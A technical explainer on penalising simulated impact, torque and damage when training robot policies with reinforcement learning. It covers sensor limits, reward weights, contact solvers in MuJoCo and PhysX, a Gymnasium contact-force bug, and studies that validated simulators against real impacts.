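# Using simulated impact, torque and damage as training penalties for robots

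## What robots cannot measure and simulators can

Engineers train many robots in physics simulators, programs that calculate how bodies move and push on one another. Training there is cheap and nothing breaks, so a robot can learn to complete a task in ways that would cause damage in reality. For example, a robot that sets a plate down in the right spot has finished its task even if it cracked the plate. Its sensors measure where its joints are, but not whether the plate cracked. A hidden cost is harm or strain that an action causes and that the robot's own sensors measure poorly or not at all. A simulator must calculate the forces between bodies in order to move them, so engineers can use those forces to penalize the robot during training. They hope the robot will then move more gently outside the simulator.

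Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, a simulator add-on that keeps a running score of damage to household objects, ran almost exactly this case. A simulated robot began each trial with a plate in its grip above a counter and had to bring it to a target. It earned more the closer the plate came, plus a large bonus on arrival. With that reward alone the robot learned to drop the plate, since falling is the quickest way down. When the researchers also subtracted a charge for damage, the robot learned to place it gently, and over 80% of trials ended with the task done and the objects essentially intact, against almost none before. (A simulated plate does not really crack. It starts with a health score of 100 and loses points, and a trial counted as safe if every object stayed above 95.)

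### Forces, torques and energy

Momentum is mass times velocity. A half-kilogram plate that falls 30 centimetres reaches the counter at about 2.4 metres per second, so its momentum is 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2 kilogram-metres per second. Impulse is force added up over time, measured in newton-seconds, and it equals the change in momentum. If the plate stops without bouncing, the counter must supply an impulse of 1.2 newton-seconds, whatever the counter is made of.

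Contact force is the force between two touching bodies, in newtons, and it depends heavily on the surface the plate lands on. If the plate stops in 5 milliseconds, the average force is 1.2 / 0.005 = 240 newtons, plus about 5 for the plate's own weight. If a deep cushion stops it in 100 milliseconds, the average is 12 newtons plus the same weight. The peak force is higher than the average, and is double the average if the force rises and falls at a steady rate. In *OopsieVerse*, a plate starts to lose health at a load of 50, which is 50 newtons for a straight impact, so the same drop damages the plate on the hard surface but not on the cushion.

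Energy, in joules, is the capacity to do work such as bending, heating or cracking something. The plate's weight of 4.9 newtons times its fall of 0.3 metres gives about 1.5 joules, all of which is either absorbed in the impact or returned as a bounce. Doubling the plate's speed doubles its momentum but quadruples its kinetic energy.

Two more quantities, joint torque and joint reaction force, apply to the robot's joints. Joint torque is the turning force at a joint, measured in newton-metres and calculated by multiplying a force by its perpendicular distance from the joint. An arm that holds the plate 0.6 metres out from the shoulder needs 4.9 × 0.6 = 2.9 newton-metres for the plate alone. Joint reaction force is the force that the joint's structure, rather than its motor, carries to hold two links together. If a 3-kilogram forearm hangs straight down with the elbow motor switched off, the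 elbow's bearings still carry 3 × 9.8 = 29 newtons. A robot can therefore overload a joint whose motor is doing almost nothing. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how humanoid robots can fall with less damage, penalises contact force, joint torque and joint reaction force as three separate terms.

### What the sensors report

Robots measure the positions and motion of their own bodies well. *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree Go1* (Smitterberg and Chen, 2026) lists the data available from a popular 12-kilogram, four-legged laboratory robot. The robot reports the angle and speed of its 12 joints and the acceleration, tilt and rotation of its body. It also estimates the torque at each joint and gives a raw number from an airbag sensor in each foot, but the manufacturer documents no unit for that number. New readings arrived about every 20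 milliseconds through the robot's high-level interface, so a 5-millisecond impact can begin and end between two readings.

*PACE* (2026), a paper on walking under disturbances, reports that most four-legged robots either have no dedicated foot-force sensors or get readings too noisy to use directly. It estimates the foot forces instead.

Motor current is the most widely available indirect evidence of force. *FACTR 2* (2026) notes that most robot arms report it, whereas dedicated force and torque sensors are usually found only on expensive arms. The robots in its experiments range from a $2,500 Piper arm to a $30,000 Franka. Most robot hands also report current but lack torque sensors at the joints, so *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) fits a map from current to torque.

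Motor torque is roughly a constant times current, so a motor with a constant of 0.1 newton-metres per ampere produces 0.5 newton-metres when it draws 5 amperes. A 9:1 gearbox raises that to 4.5 newton-metres at the joint, minus losses, which make the conversion less reliable. *An Open Torque-Controlled Modular Robot Architecture for Legged Locomotion Research* (2019) chose a 9:1 ratio partly because such gears have little friction, so that current can stand in for a torque sensor. Humanoids often use harmonic drives, compact gears with very high ratios, in which friction takes up a large part of the motor's torque, as *UKF-Based Sensor Fusion for Joint-Torque Sensorless Humanoid Robots* (2024) explains. The formula can fail outright. When *NeuralActuator* (2026) fitted a straight line from current to torque for each joint of a small arm with strongly geared motors, the lines for two of the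 joints showed torque falling as current rose.

Engineers estimate the part of a joint's torque that comes from contact by subtracting the torque that the same movement would need in empty air. Errors from friction, slack between gear teeth, temperature effects and noise end up in the estimate. *Current as Touch* (2026) adds cable tension and electrical offsets to the list and concludes that measured current is not a pure contact-force signal. *FACTR 2* still got good estimates by training a small network on ten minutes of contact-free motion to predict the empty-air torque. When a person pushed on the Franka arm, the remainder came close to the readings from the arm's built-in sensors. Another option is better hardware, such as the low-cost strain-gauge sensor that Grinberg and Ding (2025) built for each joint in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor*. It averaged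 96.4% accuracy, though their hardware test used a two-joint arm and not a walking robot.

Engineers often estimate motor torque from current, but they usually have no such estimate for the load that an impact sends through a gearbox. Current reflects the torque the motor applies. When a foot hits the floor, the force enters the gearbox from the other end, and the gear teeth must transmit it to a rotor that resists sudden acceleration. The teeth can therefore take a heavy load while the current hardly changes.

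*Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a 12-kilogram, one-legged hopping robot that completed a front flip on its first attempt. When it landed the second, it broke the sun gear, the central gear in the gearbox of one ankle motor. No sensor on the robot could measure the contact force, so the researchers had to estimate the load indirectly, from the difference between the torque the motor supplied and the torque implied by the joint's measured acceleration.

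Robots also lack measurements of the force on each part of the body, and covering a whole humanoid in touch sensors is expensive. *SixthSense* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates these forces on the Unitree G1 humanoid from joint angles, joint speeds, motor-torque estimates and body motion. The problem is partly inherent, because pushes at different places can produce nearly identical readings. The estimator gives plausible answers, and it beat the other learned estimators on the real robot. But the simulated pushes in its training data lasted between 0.4 and 1.6 seconds, and its force estimates arrive about half a second late. That delay is acceptable for a hand on the shoulder, but a hard landing is over well before the estimate arrives.

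When a robot sets a plate on a counter, the force that can crack the plate acts between the plate and the counter, but the robot touches only the plate. According to *ViTaSCOPE* (2025), such forces are hard to sense because the hand or the object blocks the camera's view, the force reaches the fingers only indirectly, and the object's shape, stiffness and exact position are uncertain. *Simultaneous Extrinsic Contact and In-Hand Pose Estimation via Distributed Tactile Sensing* (2025) estimates these forces with camera-like touch sensors in both fingers, but it relies on assumptions that rarely all hold in a kitchen: the object and its surroundings are rigid, their shapes are known in advance, and they touch at a single point.

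### Learning from a penalty

A simulator provides all these forces at every time step, the short interval by which it advances its calculation. It calculates contact forces by finding the push that keeps two bodies from passing through each other. Engineers mostly use these forces in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

Engineers train a policy, a function that turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands and is now usually a neural network. At each step, the policy receives the readings and issues a command, the simulator computes what happens next, and a formula the engineers wrote calculates a number called the reward. An episode is one run from a starting pose until success, failure or a time limit. After many episodes, the training procedure, which has no examples of the correct movement, adjusts the network so that commands that led to high reward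 become more likely.

Reward often arrives well after the command that earned it. A robot lets go of a plate, and the damage comes a quarter of a second later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from a given moment on. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of lecture notes, writes it in the standard form with a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

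G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ reduces a penalty's weight with each step into the future. For a policy that acts 50 times a second with γ = 0.99, a penalty one second away keeps about 60% of its weight. With γ = 0.95 it keeps under 8%, so a hard landing at the end of a long jump adds almost nothing to the sum.

Returns are also noisy because luck affects every episode. Most methods in this field therefore train a second network, the critic, which predicts the future return from the current situation. If the critic predicted 6 and the actual return was 2, the commands given after the prediction were probably worse than usual, and training makes them less likely. Once training ends, the robot runs without the critic.

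The hidden cost enters through the reward. In its simplest form the recipe is

r = r_task − w c

where r_task rewards progress on the task, c is the hidden cost at that step, and w is a weight that sets how much the cost matters. The subtracted term is the penalty. For the plate, Balaji and colleagues used as c the sum of mechanical, thermal and fluid damage, and set w to 2.

The weight on the penalty determines what the robot learns. Suppose a robot can either drop a plate or lower it gently. Dropping it earns a task reward of 10, because it is quick, and incurs a penalty of 4 before weighting. Lowering it gently earns a reward of 8 and incurs a penalty of 0.5.

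| Weight w | Drop the plate (10 − 4w) | Lower it gently (8 − 0.5w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.75 |
| 1 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |

The better action changes at w ≈ 0.57. Below that weight, the policy learns to drop the plate despite the penalty. Too large a weight is also harmful. Once w passes 16, holding on to the plate beats both alternatives because it has zero reward and zero penalty. Physics does not determine the right weight, which also depends on the units, since a quantity in newtons needs a different weight from one in newton-metres. A penalty also never rules out an action, because a large enough task reward will outweigh it. A constraint, by contrast, is a limit on the penalised quantity, stated separately from the reward, that the policy must stay within.

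Choosing c is at least as hard as choosing w. Often c is a proxy for the harm, used because it is easier to calculate or more reliable. Kang and colleagues penalised one such proxy from the start, the contact impulse at the hopper's foot, but the gear still broke. The ankle's motors drive the foot through a closed linkage, so a smaller impulse at the foot does not guarantee a smaller load on each motor. They therefore had the simulator calculate something closer to the harm. It divided the impulse at each contact by the time step to get a force, converted that force into a torque at each joint, and averaged the result over the interval between two commands. High values reduced the policy's reward, and above a critical load the simulator ended the episode half the time to represent a broken robot.

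The resulting policy touched down on one corner of the foot and rolled, which spread the impact over a longer time. On the real hopper, the estimated peak torque on the sun gear fell from about 21 to about 17 newton-metres, and the robot completed eight flips without a mechanical failure. The evidence for a reduction is convincing because the new landing makes physical sense and the estimated load fell both in simulation and on hardware. The size of the reduction is less certain because the comparison covers one robot and one manoeuvre, with two landings against eight, and the load was not measured directly.

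### What the finished robot has to work with

Privileged information is simulator data that engineers use in training and that the deployed robot will not have. Lee gives exact speeds, contact forces and the shape of the terrain as examples. In the work of Meng and colleagues the policy receives only body tilt and rotation, joint angles and speeds, and its own previous commands, while the critic also gets the robot's true position, velocity and centre of mass. (Some engineers go further and train a teacher policy on privileged data, which a student policy then imitates from ordinary sensor readings.)

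The simulator computes the reward using quantities that the robot cannot measure, but the deployed policy never receives them. The hopper's policy, for example, has no input for gear load, before or after training. Training changes how it moves in situations it can recognise from joint angles and body motion, favouring movements that came with lower loads in simulation. This is enough for the policy to learn to land carefully. But if the real floor is harder than any simulated one, or a gear is already worn, the policy receives no signal that its usual landing is now a bad one.

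How well such habits carry over depends on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the real robot. Some causes of this gap are mundane. For example, many simulators pause while the policy computes its next command, as Lee points out, but a real robot keeps moving.

The common remedy is domain randomization, training a policy across many simulated worlds that vary in friction, mass, delay and other properties, so that the real world is more likely to resemble one of them. Lee cautions that this helps only if the real robot's properties fall within or near the range used in training, and that a very wide range can make the policy too conservative for precise work.

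## How a simulator calculates the force of an impact

Most robot simulators treat a body as rigid, meaning it can move and turn but cannot bend, dent or crack. They advance in fixed time steps, often of 1 to 5 milliseconds, rather than searching for the exact moment of each collision, which is impractical in a busy scene. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, compared the methods that common simulators use within a step. They rewrote each method in one program so that differences in the surrounding software would not affect the results.

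### One time step

The simulator first looks for contacts. A scene with 50 shapes has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible pairs, so it rules out most of them with quick tests, such as whether spheres around the two shapes overlap, and examines the rest in detail. For each pair that touches, it stores a contact point, the direction in which the surfaces push apart, and the gap between them, which is negative if they already overlap. Simulators often simplify the shapes. MuJoCo, a simulator owned by Google DeepMind, replaces each mesh with its convex hull, according to the *Computation* chapter of its manual. The hull is roughly the shape of cling film stretched around the mesh. MuJoCo therefore treats a mug as solid unless the engineer builds it from several convex pieces.

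Next, the simulator calculates how fast each body would be moving at the end of the step if nothing touched it. Suppose a 1-kilogram object reaches the floor at 2 metres per second. Without contact, it would continue into the floor at the same speed. This example leaves out gravity, which adds only 0.05 metres per second during a 5-millisecond step.

A rigid floor has to stop it instantly. As Lee points out, an ordinary force that acts for no time cannot change a velocity, so the simulator calculates an impulse instead. Let p be the floor's impulse on the object and v the object's upward velocity afterwards. The contact must satisfy three conditions:

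p ≥ 0, v ≥ 0, p × v = 0

Suppose a 1 kg object hits the floor at 2 m/s and does not bounce. The simulator must find the floor's impulse p and the object's velocity v after the impact, with upward as positive. The floor can push but not pull (p ≥ 0), the object cannot move further into the floor (v ≥ 0), and the floor does not push on an object that is already leaving, so at least one of p and v must be zero. This non-penetration condition is an example of complementarity. An impulse changes velocity by p / m, where m is the object's mass, so v = −2 + p. If p were 0, the object would still be moving into the floor, so the only solution is v = 0 and p = 2 newton-seconds. If the object bounced, the impulse would be larger, up to 4 newton-seconds for a perfect bounce.

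Friction follows Coulomb's law, which limits the sideways impulse to the normal impulse times a friction coefficient μ. If a 1-kilogram object hits the floor with a normal impulse of 2 newton-seconds and μ is 0.5, friction can apply at most 1 newton-second sideways. If the object arrives with a sideways speed of 0.6 metres per second, friction stops the sideways motion with only 0.6 newton-seconds. If the sideways speed is 3 metres per second, friction applies the full 1 newton-second and the object keeps sliding at 2 metres per second.

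Robots touch things in several places at once, and a push at one contact changes the velocity at the others. The solver, the part of the program that finds the impulses, must therefore satisfy the conditions at every contact together. The simulator then uses the impulses to update the velocities and moves the bodies. The simulator or the user divides the impulse by the time step to get a force. A reply in *Problems about contact sensor*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, gives this formula for the raw contact data in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator.

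### The same impact at two time steps

The object's impulse is 2 newton-seconds whatever the time step, but the simulator reports a larger force when the step is shorter. A 5-millisecond step gives 2 / 0.005 = 400 newtons, and a 1-millisecond step gives 2 / 0.001 = 2,000 newtons. Many penalties use the square of the force, to penalize one hard impact more than several soft ones. With the shorter step, the square rises from 160,000 to 4,000,000, so the penalty for the same landing is 25 times as large.

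With real materials, stiffness sets the stopping time, as it did for the plate on the hard counter and on the cushion. A surface that acts like a simple spring with stiffness k, in newtons per metre, stops a mass m arriving at speed v in a time of (π/2)√(m/k), with a peak force of v√(km). For the 1-kilogram object, a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre gives a peak force of 200 newtons and a stopping time of 16 milliseconds. A surface 100 times stiffer gives 2,000 newtons and 1.6 milliseconds.

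A rigid floor has no stiffness value to use in this formula. The simulator's rules make the object stop within one step, so the calculated force depends on the length of the step instead of the stiffness of the material. The 400 newtons at 5 milliseconds happen to match the peak for a surface with a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, and the 2,000 newtons at 1 millisecond match the peak for one of 1,000,000. Shortening the step therefore changed the reported force as much as making the surface 25 times stiffer would have. A smaller time step usually makes a simulation more accurate, but here the force grows without limit as the step shrinks towards zero, rather than approaching a real value.

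### Exact, softened and iterative contact

Some solvers try to satisfy complementarity and Coulomb's law exactly. In Le Lidec and colleagues' tests on a sliding cube, only this formulation produced an energy loss that closely matched the known answer. But the problem is hard to solve in general, so these solvers are slower and less reliable, and they can run out of time before they find an answer.

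The exact conditions can also have more than one solution. When a cube rests on its four lower corners, friction at the corners can pull outward in opposite directions and cancel out. The cube stays still however large these opposing forces are, so the conditions do not determine their size. Le Lidec and colleagues found that solvers which treat one contact at a time produced such forces in a stationary cube, and they warn that real force sensors may not show them. A legged robot standing still has the same ambiguity at its feet, so training could penalize it for forces that a real robot's feet would never carry.

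MuJoCo softens the contact instead. It lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart much as a spring and a damper would. With its usual settings, MuJoCo's formulas give the object an acceleration of about

a = −(2/T) v − (1/T²) d

where v is the velocity away from the surface, d is the gap (negative when the bodies overlap) and T is a time constant, 0.02 seconds by default. At first touch the gap is zero and v is −2, so the acceleration is 200 metres per second squared and the force on 1 kilogram is about 200 newtons. The force then falls as the object slows, and the object sinks about 15 millimetres into the floor before it stops. The peak is close to 200 newtons at both time steps, because T now sets how long the stop takes.

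A user can make the floor harder by reducing T, and halving T doubles the peak force. By default, T cannot be less than two time steps, because a smaller value could make the simulation unstable. At that limit, the peak is 400 newtons with a 5-millisecond step and 2,000 newtons with a 1-millisecond step, the same as for rigid contact.

When MuJoCo solves for the contact force, it also adds a small penalty on that force. The penalty guarantees a single solution, which removes the ambiguity at the cube's corners, but it also softens the contact slightly. In Lee's example of a mass on a floor, the contact force is at first less than the object's weight, so the object sinks until the spring term makes up the difference.

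Researchers disagree about how realistic MuJoCo's soft contact is. Le Lidec and colleagues argue that the amount of softness has no physical justification and is there to make the computation easier. According to MuJoCo's manual, perfectly hard contact is an approximation too, since all real materials deform, and robot parts that touch things are often soft by design. Both points are fair, but the criticism matters more for a force penalty because the default T sets an acceleration. This makes the floor ten times as stiff for a 10-kilogram object as for a 1-kilogram object, so both sink 15 millimetres, which would not happen on a real floor. Engineers can set the stiffness and damping terms directly, as the manual recommends for matching a real system, but someone has to measure that system first.

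Softening has two smaller drawbacks. First, a sliding body can hover above the surface. Le Lidec and colleagues give the height as the time step times the friction coefficient μ times the sliding speed, which is 2.5 millimetres for a foot sliding at 1 metre per second with μ = 0.5 and a 5-millisecond step. Second, MuJoCo doesn't keep track of dents. If a finger presses into foam, pulls back and presses again before the foam has recovered, the simulator treats the foam as if it had never been dented.

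PhysX, the NVIDIA engine behind Isaac Sim and the training framework Isaac Lab, uses iterative solvers. The classic one, projected Gauss-Seidel, goes through the contacts one at a time, corrects each impulse while holding the others fixed, and repeats. Stopping after a few rounds makes it fast enough for large-scale training, but the solver may not have converged by then. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1,000-kilogram cube stacked on a 1-gram cube, and their implementations of solvers that handle one contact at a time did not converge within 10,000 rounds. Robots rarely involve such extreme mass ratios, but a heavy robot gripping a light object is a milder case of the same problem.

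PhysX also has to correct overlaps left from earlier steps. NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection* explains that the contact force should rise smoothly as bodies overlap more, because one large impulse would make the simulation jitter. A reply in another forum thread, *How are penetration forces calculated in PhysX 4 and 5*, warns that with too few rounds, the reported force can still include some of this correction. A training penalty based on that force would then penalize the robot partly for a numerical error. This becomes a serious problem when a falling humanoid's own parts overlap.

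Users also need to check which forces and which parts of the robot a reading covers. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sensors.contact_sensor.contact_sensor_data* describes its net contact force as the sum of the normal forces, without friction. If the floor pushes a foot up with 400 newtons and friction pushes it sideways with 200, the total force is 447 newtons, but the reading is 400. NVIDIA's *Contact sensor* notes that the simulation may treat a whole leg as one rigid body, while a real robot has sensors only in its foot pads, so Isaac Sim lets users restrict the reading to part of the surface.

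The solver's effect on a robot's behaviour depends on the ground. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot, Solo-12, walking under the same controller with different contact methods. The choice of method hardly affected the robot's speed on flat ground with good grip, but the speeds soon differed clearly on bumpy, slippery ground. The researchers conclude that no current method is fully satisfactory, since each sacrifices accuracy, robustness or efficiency.

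### Which figures depend on the settings

The table collects the figures for the 1-kilogram object and adds two more, the force when it lies still and the average force over a fixed 20 milliseconds.

| Quantity | 5 ms step | 1 ms step |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse, no bounce | 2 N s | 2 N s |
| Reported force, rigid contact | 400 N | 2,000 N |
| Squared force, rigid contact | 160,000 N² | 4,000,000 N² |
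| Peak force, MuJoCo with T = 0.02 s | about 200 N | about 200 N |
| Peak force, MuJoCo with the smallest T allowed | 400 N | 2,000 N |
| Average force over 20 ms, rigid contact | 100 N | 100 N |
| Force at rest | 9.8 N | 9.8 N |

The time step does not affect the impulse of an impact, which follows from the change in momentum. It also does not affect the force at rest, because the impulse per step shrinks in proportion to the step. Peak forces and their squares depend on the time step, the softness of the contact, or both. Forces at individual contacts can also depend on the solver, even when their total does not.

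Averaging over a fixed interval removes the effect of the time step. Kang and colleagues did this for their hopping robot, averaging the gear load over the interval between two commands. But an average doesn't show how abrupt the impact was. A stop in 1 millisecond and a stop in 20 milliseconds both average 100 newtons over 20 milliseconds, although the first is far more likely to crack a plate. The average and the impulse both hold steady across settings because they leave out the stopping time, which strongly affects damage.

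Force penalties are still useful within any one simulator with fixed settings. Halving the landing speed roughly halves the reported force, so the penalty favours the gentler landing. But the size of the reported force depends on those settings. An engineer who moves from a 5-millisecond to a 1-millisecond step with rigid contact may have to divide the weight on a squared-force penalty by 25 to keep the same balance between the penalty and the task. A threshold in newtons, such as the load of 50 at which a plate in *OopsieVerse* starts to lose health, has a clear meaning only together with the contact settings.

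### Stress and fracture

Even a perfectly accurate contact force would not be enough to predict whether an object breaks. A plate may withstand 240 newtons spread across its flat base but chip under the same force at one point on its rim. A rigid-body simulator can calculate the force on the plate, and the force that a robot's joint carries between two links, but not how that force spreads through the material. It describes each body's position and orientation with six numbers, and every point in the body moves with them, so the body never changes shape. Stress, the internal force per unit of area, comes from tiny changes of shape.

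Finite-element simulation divides a body into many small pieces, gives each piece the stiffness of the material, and calculates how far every corner of every piece moves. The stopping time follows from the materials and shapes, so nobody has to choose it. The stretching of each piece gives its stress, which engineers compare with the strength of the material. More elaborate versions also simulate how cracks open and grow.

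Finite elements take much more computing time than a rigid-body simulation. A plate with 10,000 corner points has 30,000 unknowns, compared with six for a rigid plate. The time steps are also much shorter, because the usual methods for impacts need each step to be no longer than the time sound takes to cross the smallest piece. In a ceramic where sound travels at 5,000 metres per second, that is 0.2 microseconds for a 1-millimetre piece. A 5-millisecond impact then takes 25,000 steps, compared with one to five in a rigid-body simulator. Training a policy can take billions of simulator steps, according to Le Lidec and colleagues, so most projects cannot calculate fracture this way at every step. Finite elements are more practical for checking a few important impacts, or for working out a simpler damage formula that a fast simulator can use. The results also depend on material data, and the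 strength of brittle objects varies a lot with small flaws that no model of an ordinary plate includes.

### An early contact penalty and its missing forces

Researchers were penalising simulated contact forces long before most of the robot projects above. OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks for reinforcement learning that dates from 2016, includes Humanoid, a two-legged figure that learns to walk forward. The Farama Foundation now maintains the collection under the name Gymnasium. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page lists the reward at each step: 5 for staying upright, plus 1.25 times the forward speed, minus a charge for large motor commands, minus a contact cost of

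5 × 10⁻⁷ × ‖F‖²

where ‖F‖² is the sum of the squared external forces and torques on the body parts. A single force of 400 newtons costs 0.08, which is trivial next to the 5 for staying upright. A force of 2,000 newtons costs 2. The contact settings therefore decide whether the robot has any real reason to step softly.

The contact cost also has an upper limit of 10. The page's list of settings applies this limit to the contact cost itself, which is the sensible reading and means the limit takes effect only at forces above about 4,500 newtons. The page's formula instead applies the limit to the squared force before multiplying by the weight, which would cap the contact cost at 0.000005 and make it meaningless.

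For several years, the penalty was missing in many installations. In *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, the GitHub user pratikac reported that the policy in Ant, a four-legged task from the same collection, receives 111 numbers, and that the 84 representing contact forces were always zero. Another user found the same in Humanoid with MuJoCo 2.0. In *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, JamesKCS (2022) reported running 10 million random steps without seeing a non-zero value, and getting non-zero forces after going back to MuJoCo 1.5.

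The bodies still landed on the floor normally, so the simulator must have been calculating contact forces. The likely cause is how it stored them. According to MuJoCo's manual, a separate routine calculates some force quantities, and it runs only if a sensor in the model requires it. Without such a sensor, a program that reads these quantities can get zeros with no warning.

The Farama Foundation's documentation confirms the fault. In Humanoid-v3 and earlier, contact forces may always be zero with versions above 2.0 of mujoco-py, the Python link to MuJoCo. In Humanoid-v4, the contact cost is always 0. Version 5 restored the cost, and the foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists the fix among that release's changes.

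Policies trained on the faulty versions were not penalized for hard contact, although the published reward included a penalty for it. They also received less information, since the force readings were part of their input. Users in pratikac's thread concluded that training methods can be validly compared only within one version. One user worried that a method that outperforms another without contact forces might do worse than it with them. The Farama Foundation estimates that hundreds or even thousands of papers have used these tasks, but it is unclear how many used the faulty versions. The fault probably did not damage any hardware, because the body models date from around 2012 and do not represent real robots.

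The same mistake is still easy to make in Newton, a newer physics engine that can run MuJoCo's solver. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* explains that the engine does not copy contact data back automatically after each step, so a user who wants to penalise contact forces has to request them with a separate command.

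## A thrown cube and a landing biped: simulated impacts against measurements

Changing only the time step can raise a simulated impact force fivefold, so engineers need measurements to tell which value, if any, is right. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared real impacts with simulated ones in MuJoCo; Drake, a simulator for designing and checking robot controllers; and Bullet, which began as an engine for computer animation.

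### 550 tosses of a cube

The researchers used 550 recordings of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube, 0.37 kilograms in mass, landing on a wooden table. The recordings give its position and orientation 148 times a second. Each simulated toss started from the real starting conditions, and an optimizer adjusted the stiffness, damping and friction of the contact until the simulated paths came as close as possible to the real ones. The error for one toss was the average over time of

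(2/l) ‖p − p̂‖² + θ²

where l is the cube's width, p and p̂ are its real and simulated positions, and θ is the angle between its real and simulated orientations.

| | Drake | MuJoCo | Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted stiffness | 10,800 N/m | 3,300 N/(kg m) | 1,800 N/m |
| Fitted damping | 0.4 s/m | 45 N s/(kg m) | 27 N s/m |
| Fitted friction coefficient | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Average position error, share of cube width | 13.5% | 25.1% | 14.9% |
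| Average rotation error | 16.5° | 21.7° | 16.5° |
| Combined error | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

A tilt test measured the real friction coefficient as 0.18, and none of the fitted values is very close. The fitted values compensate for each simulator's simplifications, so they are not measurements of the table.

The real cube barely bounced, leaving the table at about an eighth of the speed at which it arrived. An impact without a bounce is easy to simulate, because any contact rule that stops the cube and absorbs its energy gives the correct final velocity of zero. A bounce is harder because the contact must give back the right amount of energy, which requires the right balance of stiffness and damping. Drake and Bullet returned too little energy. This hardly mattered in most tosses, but occasionally the real cube bounced onto a different face while the simulated one slid without changing faces.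 A cube on the wrong face is at least 90 degrees off, and these few tosses produced most of the spread in the rotation errors.

The cube bounced more in MuJoCo, but only because the simulated contact was softer. The cube sank deeper into the table, stayed in contact longer and experienced a lower peak force. The researchers could eliminate this for a single toss by tuning the simulator, but no setting improved the average over all tosses.

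### 22 landings of a biped

Cassie is a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics. The researchers recorded 22 jumps at 2,000 readings a second, started each simulation just before touchdown, and fed in the motor torques measured on the real robot. No controller corrected the simulated motion, so any error in the landing stayed visible. They compared only the 50 milliseconds around the first impact. They left out the Bullet simulator because it cannot directly model how the spinning motors and gears resist acceleration.

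MuJoCo's error was 30.0 and Drake's was 38.0, measured as a weighted sum of squared errors with no physical unit. The fitted friction was similar, at 0.43 and 0.45. Both simulators closely matched the vertical speed of the pelvis throughout the impact. The main limit on accuracy was the model of the robot. Cassie's legs contain closed loops of rods, which Drake could not represent, so its model used a stiff spring and extra masses. The true spring constants and joint damping were also uncertain. When Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, the simulated body twisted too far in both simulators, possibly because a real foot pad resists twisting over its whole area while a simulated contact acts at a point.

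A wide range of contact settings gave almost the same error, and MuJoCo's stiffness setting had almost no effect. Acosta and colleagues conclude that engineers don't need to identify these settings precisely. That is reassuring for predicting motion, but the simulated forces could still be wrong, because the recordings can't be used to distinguish a stiff contact from a softer one.

### The same motion with a different force

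Neither experiment measured a contact force. A match in velocity means the simulated impulse is about right, but the peak force could still be wrong because the same impulse can produce different peaks, as with the plate that landed on a counter or a cushion.

Suppose the cube reaches the table at 2 metres per second and does not bounce. The table must supply an impulse of 0.37 × 2 = 0.74 newton-seconds. If the cube slows steadily to a stop in 1 millisecond, the force is 740 newtons. If it takes 5 milliseconds, the force is 148 newtons. The final velocity is zero in both cases, and the recordings have one frame every 6.8 milliseconds, so either impact can begin and end between two frames. The cube sinks 5 millimetres in the longer impact and 1 in the shorter, but that difference is less than a third of Drake's average position error of 13.5 millimetres. A fivefold error in force could therefore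 go unnoticed in the cube data.

The Cassie data are a somewhat better test of simulated force. The simulators matched how quickly the pelvis slowed, so the force that reached the upper body was probably about right. The brief spike in force when a light foot hits the floor could still be wrong, and the error measure would barely reflect it because it weighted toe-joint speed at 0.01 and pelvis speed at 100. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a later validation with the industrial simulator AGX Dynamics, also compared jumps in velocity.

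A force plate measures the force of a foot on the ground, so its readings can be used to check simulated forces. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) put one foot of a four-legged robot on a force plate while the robot rocked its body five times a second. The robot's legs contain closed linkages, which the simulator replaced with a plain chain of joints, leaving out some of the inertia. The researchers measured the gap between simulated and measured forces as a root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives large errors more weight.

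The uncorrected model's rocking speed was off by only 4% of the measured range, but its force on the foot was off by 27.1 newtons. Adding the missing motor inertia and damping cut the force error to 9.5 newtons. An engineer who checked only the rocking would have accepted both models. Training with widely varied leg masses and inertias, the usual domain randomization, reduced the force error less than the correction did. However, the foot never left the plate, so the experiment did not test impacts.

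### Torque sensors and fingertip taps

Motion can look right while torque is wrong, partly because controllers correct errors. *RoboColiseum* (2026) warns that strong feedback can hide a flawed model, so it lists position and torque errors separately for a simulated seven-joint arm. The arm's controller applies a corrective torque of 1,000 newton-metres per radian of position error. If the model is wrong by 2 newton-metres, the joint therefore shifts by only 0.002 radians, or about a tenth of a degree.

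*Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated joint torques for an arm of the same robot, the G2, with readings from torque sensors at its joints. Over 15 runs the torque errors ranged from 0.08 to 2.2 newton-metres and did not track the position errors. In one test the simulated fourth joint was within 0.07 degrees of the real angle but had a torque error of 0.66 newton-metres, while in another the fifth joint was off by 0.70 degrees with a torque error of only 0.12. This is partly because the fourth joint carries more of the arm. The 15 runs came from the recordings the researchers had used to fit the model. On a separate recording of a person steering the robot remotely, the errors were 0.7 to 4.0 newton-metres, but these were relative to torques estimated from motor current rather than sensor readings.

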